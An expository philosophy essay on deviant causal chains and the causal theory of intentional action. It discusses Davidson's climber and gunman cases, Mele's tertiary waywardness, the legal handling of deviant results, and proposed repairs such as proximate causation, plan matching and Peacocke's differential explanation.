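# Deviant Causal Chains and Process Accounts of Intentional Action

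## Why intentional action is defined by its causes

The philosophy of action studies what people do, as opposed to what merely happens to them. The causal theory of action, probably the most widely accepted theory in the field, holds that behaviour is an intentional action because suitable mental states of the agent cause it. A deviant causal chain is a counterexample in which a person has the right mental state and it causes the right behaviour, but in a way that makes the behaviour accidental. Defenders of the causal theory have tried for half a century to specify the right way. Some critics think this search is a mistake, and that intentional activity is better understood as the working of a characteristic process rather than as the final event in a causal chain.

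### Actions and mere happenings

Discussions of intentional action usually start from a question Ludwig Wittgenstein asked in 1953 about what remains if one subtracts the fact that a person's arm goes up from the fact that she raises it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, a sleeper's arm goes up because someone tickles her. She has not raised it, even if it moves exactly as it would if she were awake and waving. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume thought the difference lay in the cause, and that an action is a movement caused by a desire, a volition or an act of will. Modern causal theorists also define action by its cause, but most now say the cause is an intention, which is the state of being set on doing something rather than merely wanting to do it.

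Some of the things people do without meaning to are still their actions, while others merely happen to them. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (2001) illustrated this with spilled coffee in *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection of papers mostly from the 1960s and 1970s. A man may tip out his cup on purpose, knowing that it holds coffee. He may tip it out on purpose believing that it holds tea, in which case spilling the coffee is still his action, although he did not mean to spill coffee. Or someone may jog his hand, in which case the spilling is not his action, even though it is still correct English to say that he spilled the coffee. An account of action has to explain why the man who expected tea acted and the man whose hand was jogged did not. It also has to explain how the man who expected tea could intentionally empty the cup and unintentionally spill the coffee with a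 single movement of his hand.

Davidson answers the second problem by saying that an action is intentional under a description. A man comes home, flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a burglar to his presence. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man flipped the switch and turned on the light intentionally, but he did not alert the burglar intentionally. Since the flipping and the alerting are the same event, that event cannot simply be intentional or not. Similarly, Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain but does not intentionally kill Polonius, although the man is Polonius.

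Whether an event is an action does not vary with the description. On Davidson's test, an event is a person's action if he did it intentionally under at least one description. Alerting the burglar is an action because it is the same event as flipping the switch, which was intentional. When someone jogs a man's hand and his coffee spills, the spilling is not his action, because nothing he did in that moment was intentional under any description. Jennifer Hornsby prefers to speak of the different things a person does, so that someone who flips a switch and turns on a light does two things in one action. Either way of speaking will do, since with either we can ask whether someone did a particular thing, A, intentionally, and the causal theorists' formula has a place for A.

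### Reasons as causes

In his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", Davidson asked how an agent's reason for acting explains the action. He called such explanations rationalisations, without implying that they are excuses. He argued that each one rests on a "primary reason", which consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that the action, under the description in question, is of that kind. The paper became famous for his further claim that the primary reason causes the action.

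The attitude can be almost anything that inclines a person to act, down to a passing urge, and the person need not approve of it. Davidson imagined a man with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint, who might one day give in without ever believing that it was worth doing. The belief is more restricted. Di Nucci points out in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* that a man who flips a switch may want light, to waste energy, or to stretch his arm, as long as he believes that *flipping the switch* will achieve it. A belief about turning on the light would rationalise his turning on the light but would not explain his flipping the switch.

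A belief and a desire paired in this way justify the action in the thin sense that, from the agent's point of view, there was something to be said for it. Several philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein thought that to explain an action is only to justify it in this sense. A. I. Melden, one of Davidson's main targets, discussed a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. When we learn that he was signalling, we redescribe the raised arm in a way that makes sense of it, and Melden held that this sort of understanding has nothing to do with causes.

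Davidson replied that a person can have a reason for an action and perform the action, yet not perform it for that reason. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Larry goes to Gus the Barber. He wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either desire, with its matching belief, would justify the trip, but Larry goes only for the haircut. Justification therefore cannot distinguish the reason he acts on from the one he merely has. The difference is that he goes because he wants a haircut, and Davidson took this "because" in its ordinary causal sense.

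Davidson wrote that, failing a satisfactory alternative, the best argument for the causal scheme is that it alone promises to account for the connection between reason and action. Philosophers who explain actions by their goals, and deny that such explanations are causal, have since proposed an alternative. Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon (2016) hold that facts about what the agent would have done in other circumstances can identify the reason the agent acted for. Larry, for example, would have gone even if Gus had run out of soda, but would have stayed at home if his hair had been short. On their view, these facts depend on the purposive structure of action, not on an underlying causal relation.

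This works for Larry as described, but less well if he likes cream soda enough that he would have gone for it alone on a day when he didn't need a haircut. He would then have gone either way, yet today's trip may still have been for the haircut. A causal theorist can say that only one of the desires caused the trip, but she still has to explain what it is for a desire to cause an action in the relevant way.

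Davidson also had to show that reasons can be causes. Melden had argued that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, whereas signalling intentionally requires an intention to signal. Davidson replied that causation relates events, however they are described. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, yet the burn and the exposure to the sun are separate events. Others objected that causes require laws, and that no strict law connects desires with actions. Davidson pointed out that a witness can be certain that a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. Some law must cover the case, but it may be a law of physics or neurology that does not mention desires. These widely accepted replies establish that a reason can be a cause, but they leave open what kind of causation makes a movement an action.

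### From desire to intention

In 1963 Davidson thought he didn't need to treat intentions as a separate kind of state. He held that the phrase "the intention with which James went to church" refers to nothing and only describes James's churchgoing by giving his reason for it. He later gave this view up because someone may intend to build a squirrel house and never take a step towards building it. In that case there is no action for the phrase to describe, so the intention must be a state of the person. In "Intending" (1978) Davidson added that it would be incredible if such a state existed before the action and played no role once the action began.

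Michael Bratman (1987) based a theory on the difference between intending and wanting. A person can want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist will get them clean, yet take no steps to see one until she intends to go. Intentions control conduct, rather than just influencing it as desires do. They also settle questions, so someone who finds holidays in Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach equally attractive can decide between them by forming an intention, and then book a hotel. Bratman therefore treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which a person fills in as she reasons about means.

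Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* distinguishes intentions directed at the future from intentions directed at the present. I may intend to start my car later today, or intend to start it now. If I start it intentionally, it seems that I must have intended to start it now, since I surely intended something, and starting the car is what I intentionally did.

In 1992, David Velleman named the combined picture "the standard story." In this story, a desire for an end and a belief that some action is a means to it together cause an intention to take that action, and the intention causes the corresponding bodily movements. Velleman described the story to raise a problem for it, that of finding an agent among these states and their effects. Hornsby takes up this problem in *Agency and Alienation* and concludes that we should reject the story as philosophers usually understand it. *The Desire-Belief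 Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu 2013) defends the older view that an intention is just a desire paired with a belief, not a further state that they cause. Deviant chains are a problem whether or not intention is a separate state, because the difficulty concerns the link between the mental cause and the movement.

### "In the right way"

With intention in place, one formula can stand for the causal theory:

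> S does A intentionally if and only if S's intention to do A causes S's A-ing in the right way.

Here S is an agent and A is something she does, under a particular description. In *Deviant Formal Causation*, Paul finds that the theory has at least two conditions. A relevant intention must cause the event, and the event must accord sufficiently with what the agent intended. The formula captures the second condition by using the same A for what S intends and what she does. Its "only if" half is contested. Di Nucci notes that few philosophers endorse the Simple View, the claim that people do intentionally only what they intend, and that Bratman and others prefer more complicated conditions. Deviant chains challenge the "if" half, so the simple formula is enough for examining them.

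Davidson showed why the formula needs the words "in the right way". A cook wants a tasty stew and believes that sage would improve it. If sage falls in because someone jogs his hand, he had a reason to add it, but that reason did not cause it to fall in, so a causal theorist can say he did not add it intentionally. Requiring a cause is not enough, however, because a person's attitudes can cause, by some freak path, the very behaviour they would justify. For example, a climber's wish to be rid of the man on his rope might unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. The qualification "in the right way" excludes such cases but does not explain what is wrong with them.

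How much this matters depends on what we want the formula for. A reductive analysis defines intentional action in terms that do not presuppose it, so it must replace "in the right way" with a description of the route from intention to movement. If we can say only that the right routes are the ones people's intentions follow when they act intentionally, the definition is circular. A reader who did not already know which cases were intentional could not use it to find out.

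Davidson did not claim to have a reductive analysis of intentional action, though philosophers often credit him with one. In 1963 he denied that his two conditions on primary reasons were jointly sufficient, but he then believed that someone could characterise the right way for reasons to cause an action without circularity. Ten years later he wrote that he despaired of spelling it out. In "Intending" he called his own account "incomplete and unsatisfactory" and claimed a more modest success, a reduction that was "not definitional but ontological". He thought that acting with an intention involves only desires, beliefs, actions and the relations between them, with no mysterious acts of will, even if we cannot define it in terms of them. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, defends this "defeatism" as a valuable insight, but many later causal theorists have wanted a definition.

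It is also unclear whether "S's A-ing" refers to a finished action or to one still under way. Davidson's examples are mostly of brief actions that are already over, such as having flipped a switch. But once a woman has crossed the street, she is no longer doing anything towards crossing it. Intentional activity is intentional action considered while it is under way, and it need not end in a finished action. If a man is making an omelette when the telephone rings and he never gets back to it, he was still making one intentionally, but there is no completed omelette-making for his intention to have caused. Davidson did remark that in driving, or in swimming the Hellespont, fixed purposes give direction to the whole enterprise while the agent keeps adjusting to new information about what he is doing. However, he did not build this remark into his account of what makes an action intentional.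 Michael Thompson (2008) and Anton Ford (2018) are among those who think that a theory of action should begin with the action in progress.

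## How an intention can cause what was intended by accident

The best-known counterexamples to the causal theory, like Davidson's own examples of action, concern brief events. In *Intentional Action and Wayward Causal Chains*, Mele (1987) credits Roderick Chisholm with first formulating the problem in 1964.

### The climber, the gunman and the nephew

Davidson (1973), in *Freedom to Act*, imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be free of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would free him of both. This want and this belief unnerve him so badly that his hold loosens. The same want and belief would have given him a reason to let go, but he never chose to loosen his grip.

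Adding an intention to the climber's case doesn't solve the problem. Keil points out that the climber could already have formed the intention to let go now, and lose control of his hands as a result. *Tertiary Waywardness Tamed* (Adams 1989) describes a similar case, in which a man's intention to drop a precious vase makes him shake, and the shaking makes him drop it. Adams adds that once the shaking had started, the man would have dropped the vase even if he had changed his mind.

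Davidson took his other case from Daniel Bennett. A gunman tries to kill someone by shooting him. He misses widely, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman intentionally pulled the trigger and shot at his victim. The causal chain goes wrong only later, between the shot and the death. He wanted the man dead, and his shot caused the death, but he didn't know the pigs were there.

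In an example from Chisholm (1966), a nephew wants to kill his uncle and inherit a fortune. As Stout (2005) retells it in *Deviant causal chains and causal processes*, this desire upsets the nephew so badly at the wheel that his car goes out of control and fatally hits a pedestrian. The dead man is his uncle. The nephew's desire to kill his uncle caused the death, but the nephew did not know whom he was hitting and was not trying to hit anyone.

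### Where the chain goes wrong

The climber's case is one of primary deviance, in which the causal chain goes wrong between the mental state and the bodily movement, so that the movement is not an action. His loosening of his hold was not intentional under any description, so it fails Davidson's test for an action. The gunman's case is one of secondary deviance. He acted, but the causal chain went wrong between his action and the result he intended. Myles Brand calls roughly the same two kinds "antecedential" and "consequential" waywardness, and John Bishop calls them "basic" and "non-basic" deviance.

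Davidson spoke of internal and external chains, which suggests that the boundary is the agent's skin. An example from Ralf Stoecker, reported by Keil, shows why this is misleading. A man tries to cure his nausea by injecting himself with a substance that has no effect. He handles the needle so clumsily that the pain makes him vomit, and the vomiting cures him. The deviation occurs entirely inside his body, but the example belongs with the case of the pigs because he had already acted by injecting himself.

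The nephew is harder to place. Keil describes him as a reckless driver and groups him with the gunman, since driving recklessly is something he does. If he instead loses control of the car, as in Stout's version, and his agitated hands jerk the wheel, the swerve is no more an action than the loosening of the climber's grip. Even the reckless driver, unlike the gunman, is not doing what he does in order to kill his victim. His murderous desire affects his driving only by upsetting him, and his uncle then happens to be in the road.

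### Matching the plan

A simple added condition seems to handle the gunman's case. David Armstrong proposed that the result must come about through a chain of events that at least roughly follows the agent's practical reasoning. The gunman reasoned that if he pulled the trigger, the gun would fire, the bullet would enter the victim's body, and the victim would die. The pigs played no part in this reasoning, so Armstrong can deny that the killing was intentional.

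Davidson was unsure whether a repair of this kind could deal with every "quaint" external chain, but he thought the climber raised an insurmountable difficulty for it. The climber reasons only that loosening his hold will rid him of the weight, and this is what happens. The fault lies in how the loosening came about, so comparing the expected and actual consequences will not detect it. One might add that the belief and the want must first cause a further want, to loosen his hold. Davidson answered that we would then have to explain how the first want and the belief caused the second want, and how the second want caused the loosening. The climber's nerves could intervene at either point.

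Jerome Shaffer suggested another clause in 1968 to deal with the nephew's case. If a person needs some means to achieve an end, he achieves the end intentionally only if he brings about the means intentionally. The nephew did not run over the pedestrian intentionally, so he did not kill his uncle intentionally. The clause gives the right verdict, but it uses the word "intentionally", which a reductive analysis is supposed to define. We can apply the clause again to the means, and to whatever the agent did to bring about the means, but eventually we reach something he does without doing anything else first. Loosening one's grip is an example, so the climber's case is still a problem.

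Brand tried to block both kinds of deviance together. Mele quotes Brand's condition that a person does A intentionally if his doing A is an action and he follows a plan to do A that includes his doing A. The climber fails the first half because he does not act, and the gunman fails the second because his plan does not include a stampede. Mele then describes a case that satisfies the whole condition.

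Fred is taking a machine-marked multiple-choice test. He goes through the question sheet and circles the letters of the answers he is sure of, planning to copy them onto the answer sheet later. He is confident that the answer to question 45 is "bee", which is option *a*, but he accidentally circles *b*, which happens to be correct. Later he sees the circled *b* and fills in that space on the answer sheet, intending to give the right answer. He succeeds, and he follows his plan, which by then is simply to give the right answer by filling in *b*. Yet Mele thinks Fred clearly did not answer correctly on purpose, any more than a student who runs out of time and fills in spaces at random.

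Mele calls this tertiary waywardness. Things go wrong before the agent forms the intention he acts on, and after that everything runs normally. Fred's intention produces the movement of his hand in the usual way, and filling in the space for *b* is giving the right answer. Keil reports that Christoph Lumer thinks "chain" is strictly the wrong word for such cases, because the fault is a false assumption and not a bad causal link. In Fred's case we can say the fault is both, since a slip of the pencil produced the false assumption.

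Fred need not have had a fuller plan in mind when he filled in the answer sheet, so one cannot simply reply that he failed to follow his plan to copy out the letter beside "bee". Mele accepts that someone could have had this plan. Adams, who thinks a causal theory can deal with the case, concedes that Fred need not have had it in mind and suggests that Mele could simply add that Fred had forgotten the earlier plan. If they are right, even a careful account that examines only what happens between the intention and the result will miss some accidents.

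It is also unclear how closely events have to match a plan. Keil observes that nearly everything we do departs a little from what we expected, and that plans leave most details open. The gunman, for example, had no expectations about pigs that the stampede could contradict. We can therefore require only a rough match, but people disagree about how close it must be. Adams describes a man who shoots wildly at a burglar and hits him only because the bullet glances off a brass lamp post. Following Brand, Adams counts the hit as unintentional because the bounce was not in the plan. In Bernstein's *Deviant Causation and the Law* (2018), Jane shoots at Jacintha, intending to murder her, and the bullet kills Jacintha after bouncing off a slab of marble. Bernstein thinks that this is arguably a deviant chain, and that Jane is nonetheless arguably guilty of Jacintha's death. If we decide whether the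 match is close enough by asking whether the killing seems intentional, requiring a rough match adds nothing to the definition.

### What the cases refute

Without the words "in the right way", the causal theorist's formula is that someone does A intentionally if and only if her intention to do A causes her to do it. This makes the cause both necessary and sufficient for intentional action. The climber, the gunman and Fred are counterexamples to its sufficiency, because in their cases the cause is present but the intentional action is not. They do not show that the cause is unnecessary, because none of these cases includes an intentional action that no such mental state caused.

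Whether a case counts against a causal theory depends on what the theory is meant to define. The gunman did act, so his case is no objection to a theory of what it is to act at all. As Mele notes, the climber's case is no objection to a theory that takes actions for granted and only distinguishes the intentional ones from the rest, because the loosening of his grip was not an action. A causal theorist could protect the formula by insisting that "S's A-ing" covers only actions. That would exclude the climber's case, but the formula would no longer explain what an action is. A single reductive definition of both action and intentional action has to handle both cases.

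Davidson kept the first claim and gave up the second. In *Freedom to Act* he tried to explain what it is to be free to do something. He suggested that a person can do something intentionally if he would do it given beliefs and desires that rationalise it. The climber is a counterexample, since he has such beliefs and desires and his hold loosens, but not intentionally. Davidson concluded that his search for a causal analysis had failed. He still held that the freedom to act is a causal power, even though nobody can fully state the conditions under which people exercise it. Davidson found this result acceptable. Stout notes that a necessary condition may reveal something about our idea of action, but a complete account also needs conditions that are jointly sufficient.

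### Deviant results in court

Courts cannot leave this question open, because they have to decide what a defendant is guilty of or must pay for. Bernstein argues that deviant results cause trouble in both criminal law and tort law, the branch of civil law under which people sue for injuries. The trouble starts with the usual legal test for causation, the but-for test. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, as reproduced by Open Casebook, an act is a factual cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. The gunman's shot passes this test, because if he had not fired, the pigs would not have stampeded and the victim would have lived. How the shot led to the death makes no difference to the result.

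This affects the line between an attempted crime and a completed one. In many American states, a person is guilty of an attempt if he intends a specific crime and takes a substantial step towards it. If his actions also cause the intended result, all the elements of the completed crime appear to be present. Bernstein, whose version of the case has water buffalo instead of pigs, thinks this is the wrong result, and that a gunman whose victim dies in such an unplanned way has only attempted murder. The same problem arises in another of her cases, where the killer has barely begun to carry out her plan. Jane plans to murder Jacintha with a hatchet, but on her way to buy one, she accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian she failed to see, who is Jacintha. Jane intends to kill Jacintha at that moment, so requiring the intention and the act to coincide in time would not help.

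The climber fits the legal categories even less well. Convicting him of attempted murder seems wrong because he took no deliberate step, but Bernstein is also reluctant to let him off altogether. She tentatively suggests that voluntary manslaughter might be the closest fit.

In negligence cases, the defendant usually intended no harm, so there is no plan to compare with the result. Courts look instead at what the defendant could have foreseen. This rules out some freakish results, but not foreseeable harms that come about in unforeseeable ways. In Bernstein's example, Jacquise jumps out at Kaia, knowing that she is prone to heart attacks. Kaia laughs, gets distracted, trips over a planter, and has a heart attack from the surprise of tripping. A heart attack is the very harm Jacquise should have foreseen, but Bernstein doesn't think he should be liable for it.

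The decisions she cites do not follow a single rule. In *Bunting v. Hogsett*, a speeding engineer shut off his engine and jumped clear before a collision. The impact restarted the engine, which later struck Bunting. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that he could recover damages even though the injury came about in a bizarre way. In *Mauney v. Gulf Refining Co.*, a woman fleeing a fire that the company had negligently started tripped over a chair in her own bakery and miscarried. The court found for the company, reasoning that the company could not be expected to foresee a chair that she had not seen herself.

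Bernstein considers a rule for criminal law, suggested to her by Douglas Husak, under which a defendant would not be liable for a result that is "too remote or accidental in its occurrence" to have a just bearing on his liability or on the gravity of his offence. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal statutes, contains nearly the same words in its section on causation. The rule keeps the but-for test, so the gunman's shot still counts as a cause of the death. But a jury can find that the death by stampede was too accidental to count as murder, and convict him of attempted murder instead.

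Bernstein objects that requiring non-deviant causation in every case would excuse Jane when her bullet bounces off the marble. She adds that philosophers have not found a principled way to tell deviant causes from normal ones, and that defendants could always claim to have intended a different sort of death. Her first objection has less force against the "too remote or accidental" rule, because remoteness comes in degrees and a jury could decide that one bounce is not enough to excuse a murderer. The lack of a principled distinction is a more serious problem for philosophers than for courts. Jurors can apply the rule without defining deviance, because they decide how the accident should justly affect the defendant's guilt. A causal theorist who borrowed the rule would still have to explain which accidents make a killing unintentional.

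## Attempts to specify the right causal route

A causal theorist who wants to define intentional action must replace "in the right way" with a condition that ordinary actions meet but the accidents of the climber and the gunman do not, rather than judge each case individually. The condition can mention intentions, but not acting intentionally or exercising control.

Davidson doubted that anyone would find such a condition. On Keil's reconstruction, he reasoned that a full list of the conditions under which attitudes cause an action in the right way would amount to a strict law, according to which an action of a certain type always follows when those conditions hold. Davidson believed that no strict laws connect mental states with behaviour, because too many things can interfere. But a definition doesn't seem to require a strict law. We could use it to judge whether a movement that has already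 occurred was an action, given how it came about, even if the definition didn't imply that the movement was bound to occur.

Alvin Goldman proposed in 1970 that philosophers leave the question to science. He thought that wants and beliefs cause actions in some characteristic way, but that describing it takes neurophysiological knowledge nobody can fairly expect of a philosopher. Keil replies that scientists could not begin until someone had told them which chains to count as deviant. A frightened man's body obeys the same laws of nature as a calm man's, and we call the frightened man's movement an accident only because we already know that he didn't mean to make it.

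### Leaving no gap between intention and movement

The climber's nervousness intervenes between his state of mind and the movement of his hand, so one obvious repair is to close that gap. Brand required what he called proximate causation, meaning that there must be "no causal space" between the mental cause of an action and the start of the physiological chain that leads to the movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar idea to Mele, that someone does something intentionally only if forming the intention to do it is the proximate cause of her doing it.

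The climber fails this condition, whether his want and belief or an intention to let go unnerved him. The gunman's finger movement meets it, which is correct, because he pulled the trigger intentionally. But we cannot use the condition to decide whether he killed his victim intentionally, or extend it to cover the death. A bullet's flight always comes between the intention and the death, so a ban on gaps would mean that nobody intentionally kills anyone with a gun.

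Even for simple movements, it is unclear what "no gap" means. Bishop compares a proximate cause to a proximate point on a line. Between any two points there is another, so no point is next to any other, and the same may be true of the stages in a continuous process. Keil adds that when we act intentionally, there is normally some interval between the mental cause and the movement. Brand can answer that he forbids a gap only before the physiological chain begins. But nervousness is partly physiological too, so if Brand allows physiological events between the intention and the movement, he has to say which ones. Keil asks him to say exactly what must not happen in the meantime.

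Mele considered several points at which nervousness could interfere. The climber's intention might fail to produce any signals to his muscles. The signals might be sent but not reach his muscles, and unnerve him so that he quickly loses the intention. He might keep the intention but lose control of his hands through nervousness. Finally, the signals might reach his muscles and his fingers might start to open, which unnerves him so much that his grip gives way. In this last version, the intention starts the physiological chain without any gap, and nervousness interferes afterwards.

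Mele thinks the climber does not perform the action of dropping his partner in any of these versions. In the last one, he says, the slipping is not a "direct ballistic continuation" of the movement already under way, so the climber is not guiding it. The verdict seems right, but it now rests on guidance instead of the absence of a gap. Bishop insisted that a causal analysis succeeds only if it does not refer to exercises of control, and guidance looks like one.

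Mele also imagines agents whose bodies shut down the motor system whenever anything interferes with normal guidance. If such an agent lost his nerve, his hand would not move, or at least he would not perform the action of dropping his partner. The climber would therefore not be a counterexample to a causal definition of action for these agents. Mele admits that he has stipulated how they work. He leaves open whether human beings work the same way, and if they don't, the climber remains a problem for a causal definition of human action.

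Magill, in *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, argues that the climber is nervous because he is aware of what he is thinking of doing. He finds the same cause in Harry Frankfurt's example of a man at a party who has agreed to signal the start of a robbery by spilling his drink. When the time comes, the man's hands tremble and he spills it by accident. In both cases the intention or desire leads to a thought about the act, and the thought causes the unsteadiness that produces the movement.

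To prevent a deviant causal chain, an intention would have to move the body before the agent had time to think about the intention. Dorothy Mitchell proposed that actions come from concurrent intentions, which occur so close to the movement that the agent experiences them as accompanying it. Bishop answered that even a concurrent intention could, "at the very last minute", make the agent do involuntarily just what she intended.

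Magill adds that an intention the agent cannot fail to carry out comes too late to be a reason for acting, because reasons count in favor of actions that are still open. This objection is weak against the standard story, in which beliefs and desires supply the reasons and the intention only puts them into effect. His point about awareness is harder to answer, because an agent who can be aware of her intention can be upset by it, and a shorter interval between intention and action only makes this less likely.

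Magill proposes that the right kind of cause is something the agent is not directly aware of and so cannot become nervous about. He calls it the Will. It responds to the agent's attitudes in ways that her training and habits have shaped, and moves her body accordingly. But he has to require that it be "suitably responsive" to those attitudes, and he concedes that someone could manipulate it from outside. Even if the agent cannot become nervous about the Will, Magill still has to say what counts as a suitable response.

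John Searle (1983) dealt with the gap by distinguishing the intention a person forms beforehand from her intention in action, which accompanies the movement and causes it. One of Magill's examples suggests a reason to posit intentions in action. A woman feels a cramp coming on in her knee and decides to step up and down at the bottom of the stairs. She starts thinking about something else and is halfway up the staircase before she notices. She never formed an intention to climb the stairs, yet her steps were coordinated and she kept control of her legs. Magill concludes that she climbed intentionally, with an intention in acting that no earlier intention had caused.

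Searle required "continuous efficacy of intentional content". The intention must keep causing what happens, and must do so in virtue of what it is an intention to do. The climber seems to fail this test, since his intention only makes him nervous, and the nervousness then loosens his grip. He fails on continuity rather than content, because what upsets him is precisely what he intends to do. The version in which his fingers have already begun to open is less clear, because he may still intend to let go while his grip is slipping. We would then need a way to tell whether the intention is still causing what happens or is merely present.

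Searle's requirement is too strong for the gunman's case because, as Keil points out, the gunman can do nothing to keep his intention effective once the bullet has left the gun. The requirement therefore excludes not only the stampede but also a shot that goes straight to its target. We could read it more loosely, as requiring that the agent keep control of the consequences, but a causal theorist cannot take the notion of control for granted.

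### Matching the result to the plan

The gunman's case requires a condition on what happens after he moves his finger. Mele and Paul Moser (1994), like Armstrong, appeal to the agent's plan. They require, roughly, that she follow it when she does one thing by doing another. This condition excludes the stampede but, as Davidson saw, not the climber's loosened hold. Bishop therefore uses plan matching for only part of the problem, according to the review *Natural Agency, by John Bishop*. He has a separate condition for basic actions, which are things a person does without doing anything else first.

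Keil compares plans to novels to explain why it is hard to say how closely events must match a plan. Flaubert never says whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, so the question has no answer, whereas every real person either has one or does not. Plans contain similar blanks, which events fill in. The stampede filled a blank in the gunman's plan, but so did the exact angle of his finger, and nobody thinks the angle matters. At most, the stampede violated his assumption that things would go normally, and "normally" is no easier to define than "in the right way".

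The problem is worse when the agent hardly plans at all. The gunman might want his victim dead and not care how it happens, as long as his shot starts it. Keil calls such intentions "stoic" and suspects that nobody has them, because they would blur the distinction between what we do and what happens to us. This is not obvious, since people do sometimes stop caring how they get what they want. But even if Keil is right, the example is a problem for plan matching, because planning less makes it easier for a freak death to match the gunman's plan and surely doesn't make the killing more intentional.

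A defender could compare the result only with the agent's grounds for expecting success. The gunman expected his victim to die because he expected the bullet to hit him. The bullet missed, so those grounds failed, however little he cared about the method. This works well for the pigs case, but less well for Adams's bullet that bounces off a lamp post, which hits the victim but not along the path that gave the shooter reason to expect a hit. There may be no precise answer about such a hit, in which case the definition will be vague wherever our judgements about intentional killing are vague. That seems tolerable, provided that we can identify the clear cases without first asking whether they were intentional.

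Agents also change their plans as they go. Keil distinguishes the lucky agent from one who notices an interfering event and adjusts to it. If the gunman had seen the pigs start to run and fired again to turn them towards his victim, he would have intentionally killed the victim by means of a stampede, though he had no such plan when he first took aim. So we have to compare the result with the agent's plan at the time, including whatever he has added along the way.

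Christopher Peacocke devised a case in which nervousness is part of the plan. Freud's servant decides on Monday to break his master's vase on Wednesday. He knows that he will become nervous when he picks it up and that his nerves will make him drop it. He resolves to keep an ordinary intention to break the vase until then, and by Wednesday he has forgotten about the nerves. He picks up the vase, still intending to break it in the normal way, and drops it because he is nervous. Peacocke concludes that letting go was intentional with respect to the intention he formed on Monday, which relied on his nerves, but not with respect to the one he had on Wednesday.

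Magill replies that letting go was not an intentional action. The servant could intend that his grip would loosen, just as a person can intend any event that her actions will bring about or make more likely, and the action that brought it about was picking up the vase. Magill's reading seems better because it treats the servant's loosening grip the same way as the climber's and still lets us say that the servant broke the vase on purpose. If he is right, a movement can match a plan perfectly without being an action.

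### Sensitivity to what the agent intends

Another approach is to ask what would have happened if the agent had intended something slightly different. In a hypothetical case, a man sitting at a table intends to move his hand forward a certain distance. Sometimes he guides his hand in the ordinary way, but at other times the thought of reaching makes him nervous and his arm jerks.

| Intended reach | Guided movement | Nervous jerk |
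|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 10.5 cm | 21 cm |
| 20 cm | 19.5 cm | 20 cm |
| 30 cm | 30.5 cm | 19 cm |

When he intends to reach 20 cm, we cannot tell the guided movement from the jerk by its result. In both cases he intended to move his hand 20 cm, his intention caused his hand to move, and it moved about 20 cm. The jerk is slightly more accurate. The difference appears in the other rows. Let *i* be the intended distance and *d* the actual distance. When he guides his hand, *d* is roughly equal to *i*. When his arm jerks, *d* is roughly 20 cm whatever the value of *i*, so it matches the intended 20 cm only by luck.

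Peacocke calls the relation between intention and guided movement differential explanation, a term he introduced in 1979. Roughly, X differentially explains Y if the explanation of Y needs X and the laws used in that explanation make Y a function of X. The man's intention to move his hand 20 cm differentially explains how far his hand travels when he guides it. It does not when his arm jerks, because his nerves and the build of his arm can explain the length of the jerk without any mention of the distance he had in mind.

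The climber fails for the same reason. Sensitivity also covers differences in the situation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he would not have released his hands differently if the rope had been stickier. He also would not have behaved differently if he had realised that a safety latch fastened the rope to his hips. A climber who was letting go on purpose would have pulled his fingers free of the sticky rope or reached for the latch.

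Peacocke's definition refers to the laws used in explaining the actual movement, which limits the alternatives we should consider. If the climber had intended to tie the rope to a rock, he might have stayed calm and tied it. In that sense a different intention would have produced correspondingly different behaviour, even though his actual loosening was an accident. We should therefore keep the nervousness in place and ask what it would have produced given other intentions. If the climber had intended to loosen his grip by half, for example, or to let go with his left hand only, the same nervousness would presumably have loosened both hands completely.

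What the gunman intends also makes no difference to what the pigs do. If he had aimed to wound his victim in the leg, or had aimed at someone standing nearby, the same wild shot would have stampeded the herd and the pigs would still have trampled the same man to death. The death depends on his intention only in that he would not have fired without it, and every deviant chain includes a dependence this coarse. Bishop keeps plan matching as well because a result like this lies beyond the basic action.

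A sensitive process need not be reliable. Peacocke imagines a substance that happens to be present in a person's brain and stops her neural messages from becoming scrambled. Without it, her movements would generally not match her intentions. When it is present, she can act intentionally, although only luck makes her able to act at all. Requiring reliability would wrongly exclude her actions from counting as intentional. Luck gives her the capacity to act, whereas in the case of the arm jerk it produces the match between the man's intention and his arm's movement.

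In a more serious counterexample, the nervousness is sensitive to what the man at the table intends. Suppose he becomes more nervous the further he intends to reach, and his jerks grow in exact proportion, so that an intention to reach 10 cm produces a 10 cm jerk and an intention to reach 30 cm produces a 30 cm jerk. The length of the jerk is then a function of what he intends, but his arm still shoots out because he is nervous, and the movement feels to him like something that is happening to him.

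We might try to exclude this jerk by pointing out that he cannot correct it. People usually correct their movements as they make them, with the help of feedback from their eyes and muscles, and Bishop builds feedback into his definition. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* quotes it in full. In simplified form, it says that a person M performs the basic intentional action of doing A if and only if:

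1. M has a basic intention to do A; and
2. this intention causes M to produce behaviour of the type that doing A involves, where
   - the causal mechanism satisfies the sensitivity condition, and
   - if the mechanism involves feedback, the feedback signal goes back to M's central mental processes "if to anyone's".

Bishop added the last clause mainly to deal with cases like Peacocke's neurophysiologist, who reads a patient's intention from his brain and then stimulates his nerves to produce the movement. The clause does not rule out the graded jerk, because it applies only *if* there is feedback, and the jerk is over too quickly for any. Bishop needs the "if" because some intentional actions, such as deliberately blinking, also happen too fast for feedback to affect them. Requiring feedback in every case would exclude the blink as well as the jerk.

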